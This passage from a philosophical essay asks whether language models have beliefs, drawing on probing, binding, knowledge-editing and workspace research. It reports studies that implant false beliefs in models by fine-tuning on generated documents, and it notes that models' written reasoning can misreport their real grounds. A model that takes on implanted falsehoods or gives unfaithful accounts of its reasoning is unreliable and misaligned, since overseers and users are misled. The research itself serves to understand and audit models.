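However, behaviour is also ambiguous, because the same action can follow from different beliefs. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is closed, and the detour takes an extra 20 minutes. If finding the bridge closed would delay her by 5 minutes, she expects to lose only half a minute by trying it. If it would delay her by 5 hours because she would miss the last ferry, she expects to lose 30 minutes, so she takes the detour. The higher stakes have changed her route without changing her belief. Someone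 who began to accept that the bridge was closed when the stakes rose would take the same detour.

To help distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers could give a model the walker's problem with low stakes and then with high stakes, and compare its activations for "The bridge is closed". If their position along the truth direction stays the same while the recommended route changes, the direction behaves as a representation of belief should. If their position changes with the stakes, the direction looks more like a representation of acceptance.

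The same prediction follows from the standard rule for updating beliefs. After learning *E*, a believer's confidence in *p* should equal her earlier confidence in *p* given *E*. The ferry's departure time has no bearing on whether the bridge is closed, so P(*p* given *E*) = P(*p*), and learning the departure time should not change her confidence in *p*. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this rule but leave changes over time out of their standards, partly because researchers had no sophisticated way to measure them with probes. Friedman and Duede's objection is a good reason to add a standard for such changes.

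Their objection therefore counts strongly against inferring belief from a probe's score on a list of facts, but much less against looking inside models while varying the context. They themselves say that internal methods are worth pursuing and that designing a dataset to separate belief from acceptance would itself be a research task.

*When role playing do models believe what they say*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments that combine the two approaches. The researchers gave models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, personas who would endorse false claims that people once believed, so that what the persona would say differed from what is true. They induced the personas in four ways, from light to heavy, and used truth probes and behavioural tests to measure how deeply the model held the persona's claims. They report that the model internalised what it said in character to varying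 degrees across the fine-tuning methods, which suggests there may be no sharp line between playing a part and believing what one says.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) compares probe readings with whether models retract their answers. The probes tended to read "correct" for answers the models stood by and "incorrect" for those they retracted, even when the readings were factually wrong. Steering along the direction changed whether the models retracted, so the link was causal. This is better evidence of belief than probe accuracy alone, because a false reading explains a model's mistake, as a false belief would. It doesn't rule out acceptance, since a model that accepted its answer for the sake of the conversation might also stand by it.

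### Must a belief be easy to decode?

According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a state that researchers couldn't easily interpret or measure wouldn't "fruitfully play the role of belief", even if it played that role inside the model. This is a reasonable claim about what is useful to researchers, but it would be a very odd claim about what belief is, because people had beliefs long before anyone could scan a brain.

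Suppose a model stores +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. An engineer edits the weights so that the model reverses the sign for statements about cities and later layers reverse it back. The model's output is then the same as before for every prompt. A probe trained on statements about numbers would now misclassify every statement about cities, so the representation would fail the standard of uniformity. But it would be hard to argue that the model had stopped believing that Paris is in France.

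How easily researchers can decode a state also depends on the categories they look for. Friedman and Duede note that in the Othello experiments, classifying the game's features by black and white gave very different results from classifying them by whose turn it was, even though the model hadn't changed.

Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They also say that whether representations count as uniform depends on the available techniques. If researchers had a theory that predicted where to look for each kind of statement, they could recover uniformity even if the representations were in different layers. But if uniformity were required for belief by definition, a model could then acquire beliefs just because researchers developed a better method, so uniformity makes more sense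 as a condition for finding out what a model believes.

A related requirement does concern the model. The parts of the model that need a piece of information must have access to it, in whatever form it is stored. If a model could use "Paris is in France" to answer a quiz question but not to plan a train journey, its representation of that fact would play only part of the role of a belief. The engineer's changes don't affect this kind of access.

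### A lean notion of belief

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. Mendozza and Søgaard connect their results with minimal functionalism, a version with relatively few requirements. Such a view might require a state to carry information about how things are, change in response to evidence, and combine with other information to guide the system's behavior. It wouldn't require consciousness, a body or sentences in an inner language.

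One argument for a lean notion of belief is that people already apply one to animals. A dog that waits at the door when it hears a car seems to believe that its owner is home, and it doesn't need views about negated sentences or consistent probabilities to do so. A stricter notion that excluded the dog would fit poorly with what people normally mean by belief. Anyone who attributes beliefs to the dog but not to a language model would need to identify the relevant difference between them.

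The lean notion also keeps the part of belief that explains behaviour. If we attribute to the model advising the walker the belief that the bridge is open, we can predict what it will recommend for different journeys and how it will respond to a report that the bridge has collapsed. Herrmann and Levinstein think true beliefs could explain skilled performance even in a model without desires. If so, researchers can study belief without first settling whether the model wants anything.

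Critics may reply that this makes belief too easy to have. A thermostat carries information about the temperature, responds when it changes and controls the boiler. But its reading is used only to control the boiler, and can't combine with other representations because the thermostat has none. Dretske excludes thermostats on similar grounds, by requiring an integrated set of representations. Some cases will still fall in between, and how much integration to require may be partly a choice about how to use the word "belief".

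A lean notion of belief can still respect Hofweber and colleagues' point about truth. Suppose a model read that the bridge had collapsed but continued to treat it as open only because the user wanted to cross it. The model's state would then depend on the user's wishes rather than on the facts, which would make that state a poor candidate for a belief, even if the same direction was accurate about cities.

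## Whether beliefs must be built like sentences

Someone who believes that Ann loves Bo can conclude that somebody loves Bo. If she learns that Bo is a dentist, she can conclude that Ann loves a dentist. Fodor thought people can draw such conclusions because the belief has a structure like a sentence's, with separate parts for Ann, Bo and loving. Many representationalists disagree, but if Fodor was right, researchers looking for beliefs in a language model have to find those parts and how they fit together, not just a record that some sentence is true.

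### A language of thought

According to Fodor, people think in an inner language, which he called the language of thought. Its symbols are reusable, so the symbol for Ann in "Ann loves Bo" also occurs in "Ann is tall". The meaning of a thought depends on its symbols and their arrangement, which is why "Bo loves Ann" differs in meaning from "Ann loves Bo". Mental processes respond to the arrangement too. For example, a thinker can use the same rule to infer "P" from "P and Q", whether P is about dentists or the capital of France.

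A thinker with symbols for 100 people and 10 relations can reuse those 110 symbols to form 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 thoughts like "Ann loves Bo". If one thought can be part of another, as in "Cy hopes that Ann loves Bo", there is no limit to how many thoughts the thinker can form.

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think "Ann loves Bo" can also think "Bo loves Ann", even if they believe only one of them. A tourist who memorised one of these sentences whole from a phrasebook might be unable to say the other, but nobody seems to be limited in this way in their own thoughts. Structured representations explain why, since the two thoughts have the same parts and combine them in the same way.

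Fodor and Pylyshyn used systematicity to pose a dilemma for connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple connected units. As McLaughlin puts it in *Systematicity redux* (2009), connectionism is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and it isn't an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one. In the second case, the network would run the inner language as a computer's circuits run a program.

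Only the charge of inadequacy threatens the idea that language models have beliefs. Connectionists wanted a rival to Fodor's theory, so they would have failed if their networks turned out to implement it. But a language model that implemented a language of thought would have the kind of state that Fodor took beliefs to be.

The language agents discussed in *AI Wellbeing* store their memories and goals as English sentences, and the paper concludes that English is their language of thought. The stored sentences have reusable words and a grammar, as Fodor's account requires. However, the agents fully fit that account only if the underlying language model's processing is sensitive to the sentences' structure.

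Evidence is mixed on whether neural networks can handle new combinations. Researchers test this by training a network on artificial data that leaves some combinations out. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are almost perfect when a familiar word appears in a new place in a familiar structure, but fail almost completely when the structure is new, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cup on the table in the room". Later work attributes these failures partly to accidental features of the tests, and transformers did significantly better when those features were removed.

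In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages. The model then followed new instructions as accurately as people did and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than its training had included. How much this matters depends on whether the model is compared with a perfect symbol-processor or with a person. For belief, people are the fairer comparison, because they have beliefs without being perfectly systematic.

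### Putting structure into vectors

A transformer works with vectors, and adding vectors doesn't preserve who does what. Suppose the vector for Ann is (1, 2) and the vector for Bo is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) whether Ann loves Bo or Bo loves Ann. But Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in neural networks. One of the best known is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky set out in 1990.

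Smolensky's method uses a vector for each role as well as for each filler, the thing that occupies the role. Let the vector for the lover be (1, 1) and the vector for the beloved be (1, −1). To bind a filler to a role, multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's:

Ann as lover: (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Bo as beloved: (3 × 1, 3 × −1, 1 × 1, 1 × −1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

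The vector for "Ann loves Bo" is the sum of these, (4, −2, 3, 1). For "Bo loves Ann", the same method gives (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1). The two thoughts now have different vectors, although they use the same fillers and roles.

We can also recover the fillers. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), we split it into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). We multiply each pair by the lover's vector, number by number, and add the results, which gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role's vector, gives (1, 2), which is Ann. The same steps with the beloved's vector give 6 and 2, then (3, 1), which is Bo. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles.

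Every number in (4, −2, 3, 1) depends on both Ann and Bo, so no section of the vector stands for Ann alone. Fodor and McLaughlin objected in 1990 that parts like these aren't really present in the whole the way the word "Ann" is present in a sentence, so they can't cause anything. But a later stage of the network can do the calculation above and respond to whoever the lover is. The size of the vectors is a more practical problem. If each filler takes 1,000 numbers and each role takes 10, a thought takes 10,000 numbers, and another thought that uses it as a filler takes 100,000. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) concluded that it was generally unclear whether such proposals, including Smolensky's, met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

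### How language models bind

A language model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to track which colour goes with which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found a mechanism for this in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families. The model attaches matching vectors, called binding IDs, to things that belong together. In simplified form, the activation for "square" is a vector for squares plus a binding ID, and the activation for "green" is a vector for green plus the matching binding ID. "Square" and "green" have separate tokens, so the model can bind them by addition instead of Smolensky's multiplication.

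*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models also bind in other ways. Suppose a text lists what each of twenty people is drinking. A model could find Ann's drink from her place in the list, from her name, or through a direct pointer to the drink. In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, position worked well near the beginning and end of the text but was unreliable in the middle, where the models relied on the other two methods. This is less uniform than a language of thought in which the same rule applies wherever a symbol occurs.

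*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested candidate statements about small imaginary worlds, such as what each beaker in a row contains. It turned each statement into a sentence and had a classifier compare the encoded sentence with the model's activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) instead used binding to read whole propositions from activations, with probes that assemble each proposition from its parts.

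The experiment used Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. Each text gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, making six propositions. Separate probes detected names, countries, occupations and foods. The country probe, for instance, has a direction for each country, calculated from average activations. For each token, it outputs the country whose direction best matches the activation, or none if every match is too weak. To find who lives in Italy, the method compares the tag in the activation for "Italy" with the tag in each name's activation and picks the name with the most similar one.

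Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations as well. They also asked the model directly about each person. The table gives the average Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded and correct lists divided by the number in either.

| Texts | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
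| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish translations, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The scores are high partly because they include credit for partly correct answers. The probes got all six propositions right for 97 per cent of the template texts, but for only 55 per cent of the stories and 26 per cent of the translations. Binding made a large difference, since the index on template sentences fell to 0.33 when Feng and colleagues compared tags in a randomly chosen part of the activation instead. A method that recognised every word but gave half the attributes to the wrong person would get the same score, because only three of the nine different propositions in its answer and the correct one would appear in both.

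They also tested whether the model uses the tags. In texts about three people, they swapped the tags of two of them, changing only 50 of an activation's 5,120 dimensions. The model then answered as though those two people had exchanged countries. A swap counted as a success only if the model still answered correctly about the third person. Changing random sets of dimensions didn't produce this result.

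The last two rows of the table show that a model can keep an accurate record of a text while giving wrong answers about it. But the record isn't always accurate. When a text described someone in a job stereotypical of the other gender, the model's answers were often wrong, and the probes were biased in the same direction, though less so. The stereotype had apparently affected the binding as well as the answer. Even an accurate record needn't be a belief, since a model can record that the novel places Paris in Italy without believing that Paris is there.

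The probes also recover less structure than their output suggests. They output "Greg *lives in* Italy" only because Italy is a country and living somewhere is the only relation between people and countries in the experiment. If Greg left Italy in the story, the output would presumably be the same. The probes also couldn't handle Fodor and Pylyshyn's kind of example. The similarity measure is symmetric, so it could show that Ann and Bo belong together but not which of them loves the other. Showing that would require something like Smolensky's roles, which Feng and colleagues suggest as a next step. Even with simple facts about three people, the measure didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third.

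### What a truth direction leaves out

A truth direction contains even less structure. The probe computes a single number, θ·*x*, from the activation. If Ann and Bo love each other, "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann" should both score near the true end, as should "Paris is in France". The number doesn't show which of these sentences the model was given, or that two of them have the same parts. Researchers know which sentence the number is about only because they chose it. At most, then, the direction shows whether the model treats a sentence as true.

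The rest of the activation, or the activations for earlier tokens, may contain the parts. In Fodor's formula, a truth direction is a better candidate for part of the relation R than for the representation #P#. But then the model has to connect each truth value to the right proposition. Given "Ann thinks Bo lives in Peru, but he lives in Laos", it needs to mark "Bo lives in Peru" as false and "Bo lives in Laos" as true. Propositional probes don't show how it could do this, because they list propositions without indicating whether the model takes them to be true.

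### Can a network have separate beliefs?

In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that certain neural networks can't have beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. Suppose Ann believes that a café sells good cake and that Bo works there. Either belief could lead her to go there, and it makes sense to ask which one did. On the ordinary understanding, then, beliefs must be separate states, each of which can be active and have effects while the others are inactive.

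Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. They then trained a second network on the same 16 plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and nothing in it corresponded to the extra proposition. Information about all the propositions was spread across the same weights, so it made no sense to ask which proposition had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, people don't have beliefs.

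Later research shows that a distributed network can contain states that are separately active. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* discusses a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation with a much larger set of units. This one had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively.

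However, the Golden Gate Bridge is something to have beliefs about, not a belief. A truth direction doesn't provide separate beliefs either, because every statement uses the same one. The tag swaps come closer to changing separate beliefs, because they changed where the model placed two people without changing where it placed the third. But they involve activations, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already answered similar suggestions by arguing that beliefs last much longer than activations. Their argument about lasting beliefs, such as the belief that dogs have fur, therefore has to be tested on the weights.

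### Beliefs as maps

Another reply is that beliefs don't need to be separate states. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare a person's beliefs to a map. A map of France shows that Paris is north of Lyon, but no piece of it means only that. It takes 200 numbers to give the positions of 100 cities, and those numbers determine all 4,950 distances between them. Moving Paris on the map changes its distance from all 99 other cities at once, while someone who kept a list of sentences could change one of those distances and leave the other 98 unchanged.

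Maps are systematic too. If a map can show Paris north of Lyon, it can also show Lyon north of Paris. Elisabeth Camp argues that a creature could therefore think systematically with maps, by rearranging reusable markers in space instead of words in a sentence. If she is right, systematicity shows that thoughts are structured, but not that they are structured like sentences. But an ordinary map can't easily show that Bo is in either Peru or Laos, or that some city has a cathedral without showing which city, so a thinker with such beliefs needs something more than a map.

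Language models may use both maps and sentence-like structures. The city locations that a probe recovered from Llama 2 look like a map, while binding tags look more like a way of building sentences. To test whether the locations work as a map, researchers could change the model's internal location for Paris and then ask how far Paris is from several other cities. If the model uses a map, all the answers should change together and remain consistent with one another.

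A model doesn't necessarily keep one complete map of a situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which the contents of seven boxes change. Probes of the final token's activation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 found no consistent record of all the boxes. The model could still keep records of individual boxes at other tokens and combine them when a question requires it. The result counts against a single overall picture, but a language of thought doesn't require one, and neither do some versions of the map view.

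### Chalmers's programme

David Chalmers wants researchers to decode a model's attitudes whatever form they take, a project he calls propositional interpretability. He points out that a model with active concepts for killing and humans could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. It also matters whether the model has a proposition as a goal, believes it, or only supposes it.

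The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers compares this with a 1974 thought experiment in which David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Researchers can come close to that situation with an AI system.

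Chalmers doesn't assume that AI systems have a language of thought, or even minds. His "generalized propositional attitudes" include a thermostat's representation of the temperature and map-like states, whose content could be a spatial layout or the set of possible situations in which the map is accurate. His project of logging these attitudes can therefore go ahead without settling what belief is, but for the same reason we couldn't conclude from a complete log that its entries were beliefs.

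A log can't be complete, because someone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or especially significant attitudes, but no current method can do even that. Ordinary probes test propositions that researchers choose in advance, and researchers must know which propositions are true to train the probes. Feng and colleagues' probes can list propositions nobody chose individually, but only from a fixed vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of concepts in advance, but they don't show how the concepts combine. When a model writes out its reasoning, the propositions are already in words, but the text can leave out important steps or misreport why the model gave its answer.

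Attitudes are even harder to identify. Probes are designed to detect something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals, because training a probe for goals would require independent information about the system's goals. Friedman and Duede raise a similar difficulty about telling belief from acceptance.

There is also no complete theory of which computational facts give a system which attitudes. On many theories, the content of an attitude depends partly on the system's surroundings, so researchers might need information that the model's activations don't contain. Chalmers gives the example of water. If researchers can't establish that a model's state is about H₂O, they could record it as being about "the clear liquid around here", which would usually explain the model's behaviour just as well.

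## Stored, computed and tacit beliefs

Most people would agree that wild zebras don't wear coats, although few have ever thought about it. It seems wrong to say that they start believing it only when someone asks. People seem to have countless beliefs like this, which is a problem for representationalists, because a brain has no room for a separate representation of each one. Language models add a further difficulty, because their weights persist from one text to the next but contain nothing that looks like a sentence, while the activations in which probes find a judgement of truth are specific to a single text.

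### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

In 1982 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. As Spitzer explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system represents something explicitly if it stores an item with that content and can interpret and use it. It represents something implicitly if the content follows logically from what it represents explicitly. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it never draws the conclusion.

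A tacit representation is part of how a system works. A pocket calculator gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up a rule, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic. A calculator that looked up each sum in a table would represent the same sums explicitly.

Representationalists usually reply to the zebra example that the belief is implicit. People store a core of beliefs, such as that coats are clothes and that wild animals don't wear clothes, and can derive the rest. The derivation has to be easy, because otherwise anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. A stricter reply, based on a distinction Robert Audi drew in 1994, is that people had only a disposition to form the belief about zebras, and formed it when someone asked. This reply keeps one representation for each belief, but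 denies that people have many of the beliefs they ordinarily attribute to one another.

*When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (Kirsh, 1990) ties explicitness to how easily a system can use the information. For example, a reader can see at a glance that 1,001 is odd but has to do some work to find that 13 divides it. If the same number is written as 7 × 11 × 13, the divisor is obvious and the size takes work. So information can be explicit for one purpose and not for another, and explicitness comes in degrees. Likewise, how many consequences of the stored core a person believes depends on how much work she can do to reach them before we say that she is finding something out.

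Dennett's best-known example, quoted by Cummins (1986) in *Inexplicit Information*, is a designer's remark about a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark helped to predict the program's play, since opponents could usually chase the queen around the board. But none of the program's explicit representations had that content, and the example doesn't involve deriving anything.

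Cummins describes two ways this could happen. Suppose the program evaluates moves by its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. If the scoring rewards aggression, which is rarely possible in the opening, the program will often turn to the queen too soon. Or it may defend its knights so badly that good opponents regularly force the queen out, in which case the tendency depends partly on the opponents' play.

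Cummins denies that the chess program would believe it should bring the queen out early, even if it contained an instruction to do so. It would just execute the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. He holds that a belief must be a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces are comes close to meeting these conditions.

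Spitzer argues that tacit representations are real representations, because a calculator's circuits carry information about how to add and have the function of carrying it. She and Cummins can both be right, since a calculator could represent how to add without believing anything about numbers. The distinction matters when people describe chatbots, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone may behave as if it thought its users were always right, though no state inside it represents them as right.

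### Three places to look for a model's beliefs

One view is that a model's beliefs are in its weights. People keep their lasting beliefs while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is in France, and a model's weights likewise stay the same when nobody is using it. But a model uses its weights by multiplying activations by them, which looks more like what a calculator's circuits do than like someone consulting a list of sentences.

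Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, call a model's beliefs explicit if they appear directly in its training data, and implicit if the model put them together itself. For example, a model might combine "fish have gills" with "swallows fly as if swimming" and conclude that swallows are fish. This classifies beliefs by where they came from, which doesn't help define stored beliefs, because a sentence can appear in the training data without leaving anything the model can use. Niwa and colleagues identified the beliefs behind an answer by having the model fill in the missing fact that would lead to it, so their evidence is also text and not an internal state.

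Another answer is that the belief is the activation that represents a statement as true. Activations are better candidates for being true or false, and later layers can use them. But on this view, the model has no beliefs about Paris until Paris comes up in a text, and those beliefs last only as long as the text does.

The remaining answer is that the belief is the weights' disposition to produce the activation. The model believes that Paris is in France if, across a wide range of texts that raise the question, its weights produce an activation that represents this as true and later layers use it accordingly. This also covers statements that never appeared in its training, such as the one about zebras. The view is still representationalist because the disposition is to produce an internal representation, and an alien that behaved the same way without one wouldn't have the belief. It needs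 a limit like Kirsh's, because a model that could accept a theorem only after ten pages of reasoning doesn't already believe it.

### Locating and editing a fact

If facts are separate items in the weights, researchers should be able to find one and replace it. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a method called causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests the method. In one example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability this restores. If it rises to 0.462, the copied activations have restored half of the lost probability.

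On average, the largest effects came from fairly early layers, so Meng and colleagues edited the weights there. Their method, ROME, treats a matrix of weights *W* as a memory. The activation for a subject is a key *k*, and *Wk* is the information the memory returns. To make it return *v** instead, the method changes the matrix to

*W*′ = *W* + (*v** − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ, with *u*·*k* = 1

For any other subject, with key *k*₂, the output changes by (*v** − *Wk*)(*u*·*k*₂). Suppose the key for Paris is (1, 0) and the key for Marseille is (0.6, 0.8). If *u* is (1, 0), an edit that moves Paris to Italy also changes the output for Marseille, by 60 per cent of the change for Paris. If *u* is (1, −0.75), the output for Marseille stays the same. ROME uses statistics about many subjects to choose a *u* that disturbs the others as little as possible. The need for this precaution shows that the facts share weights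 and aren't stored as separate entries.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, where the method is usually applied, the edits achieved on average 99 per cent of the possible increase in the probability of the false answer. But the size of the tracing effect at that layer correlated slightly negatively with the edit's success (−0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

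Edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible increase in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This high success rate matters more than the correlation for the question of where beliefs are. A postal worker can redirect a letter at any sorting office on its route, and the new destination doesn't show where the sender wrote the address. Similarly, changing a model's answer by editing a layer doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

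These results come from a model released in 2021, but later editing methods haven't made it easy to replace a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit, which they describe as state of the art, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They split detailed false stories into single-sentence edits. The edited model often adopted one part or consequence of a story without forming a coherent belief. The method may be at fault, but the result fits the idea that a belief involves more than one association in the weights.

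The reversal curse, a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named in 2023, also suggests that stored facts don't work like sentences. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Yet models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. In Kirsh's terms, the weights made the fact usable with little computation in only one direction, while the activations computed from a sentence in the prompt made it usable in both.

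The reversal curse describes how models learned from their training text, not a limit on what networks can store. In 2024, other researchers reduced it by also training models on text in reverse order.

### Implanting a belief with documents

Slocum and colleagues had much more success by fine-tuning the model on documents that treated a false claim as true, without trying to locate the fact. For each claim, they generated 40,000 of these documents, including news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with the same number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

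A model trained on the cake documents used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A carefully written prompt could produce similar effects, but prompted models often abandoned the false claim when researchers told them that their training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models trained on documents mostly defended the claim in these tests, except when it contradicted basic knowledge.

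The researchers also trained truth probes on 200 general knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes labelled the implanted version true and the original false. But the probes did the same for claims that came only from a prompt. A probe applied to one text therefore couldn't distinguish a claim the model would defend from one it would soon give up. This counts against the view that the activation is the belief and favours the view that the belief is a disposition, because the two cases differed in how the models responded across conversations.

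Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test, looking for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, added 20 facts to the test without implanting them, and repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts to classify the remaining one. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

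The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording, so detecting an implanted claim doesn't mean that the model disbelieved it. The probe's failures are more informative because, on these plausible claims, it found no linear difference between an implanted falsehood and ordinary knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues had trained their standard probes on the edited model, so the probes could have adapted to changes that the new training made. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, removed this possibility by finding a truth direction in Qwen3-32B before the new training and keeping it fixed. They then trained copies of the model on documents that described AI users as mainly helpful, exploitative, ambitious or task-focused. In each copy, the activations for claims from its own documents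 were closer to the true end of this direction than those for the competing claims.

The training also affected decisions. In a game where players could send up to $10 to a partner, models trained on the exploitative descriptions sent $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. When they had no record of the partner's behavior, they sent more than the original model did, even though they reported less trust in people. Their decisions therefore don't follow simply from the belief that the documents described.

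*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method between prompting and ordinary document training. It trains a model on documents that agree with whatever facts appear in a marked block at the start of the text. The weights store a general tendency to accept marked facts, but each particular fact is only in the prompt. This method worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the belief held up less well in argument than one implanted by training on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

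### Facts a model can put into words

In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper looks for information in a form that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation affects the model's final activations at that token and later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

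*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into word scores, as the model does in its last layer, gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output at some point.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list at intermediate layers included "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept produced the matching answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the concept worked at earlier layers than replacing the answer directly, which suggests that the model found the animal first and then the number of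 legs.

Removing the ten strongest of these components at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions that the model could answer by recall. A model can therefore use a stored fact without putting it into this form, but it seems to need the form to combine facts. Combining facts in this way is close to what Cummins meant by using a representation as a premise.

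Line length is the clearest example of information that a model uses without making it explicit in this sense. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared on the lists. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines.

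The model's representation of line length doesn't quite fit Dennett's categories. The model works out the length afresh for each passage, so the length isn't built in as arithmetic is in a calculator. Its form helps the model break lines, but the model has to convert it before reporting the number. Kirsh's idea that information can be explicit for one use and not for another describes this better.

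The method can find only concepts whose name is a single token, so it may miss others that the model represents. A word can also appear on the lists without affecting how the model does the task. "Spanish" appeared when the model continued a Spanish passage, but replacing it with "French" left the continuation in Spanish. The lists contain words, not propositions, so "spider" could appear whether the model believed the animal was a spider or only supposed it for a story.

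Even in the spider example, the list doesn't include the statement that spiders have eight legs. The weights take the model from "spider" to 8 much as a rule would, and by Cummins's standard, executing a rule isn't believing it. But if someone asks the same model whether spiders have eight legs, it may produce an activation that represents the statement as true, and it can then reason from that representation or revise it in light of evidence. If the belief is a disposition to produce such an activation, the model can have the belief in both cases, although the belief is explicit only in the second.

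## Conflicting beliefs inside one model

If a belief is a disposition of a model's weights, the same weights could lead the model to represent a claim as true in one text and false in another. The model would then seem to have two contradictory beliefs, or perhaps no belief about the claim. People also contradict themselves, and philosophers have a theory of how this is possible.

### Beliefs in fragments

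In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the railway would be at least 50 degrees apart (90 − 20 − 20), so the third would be false.

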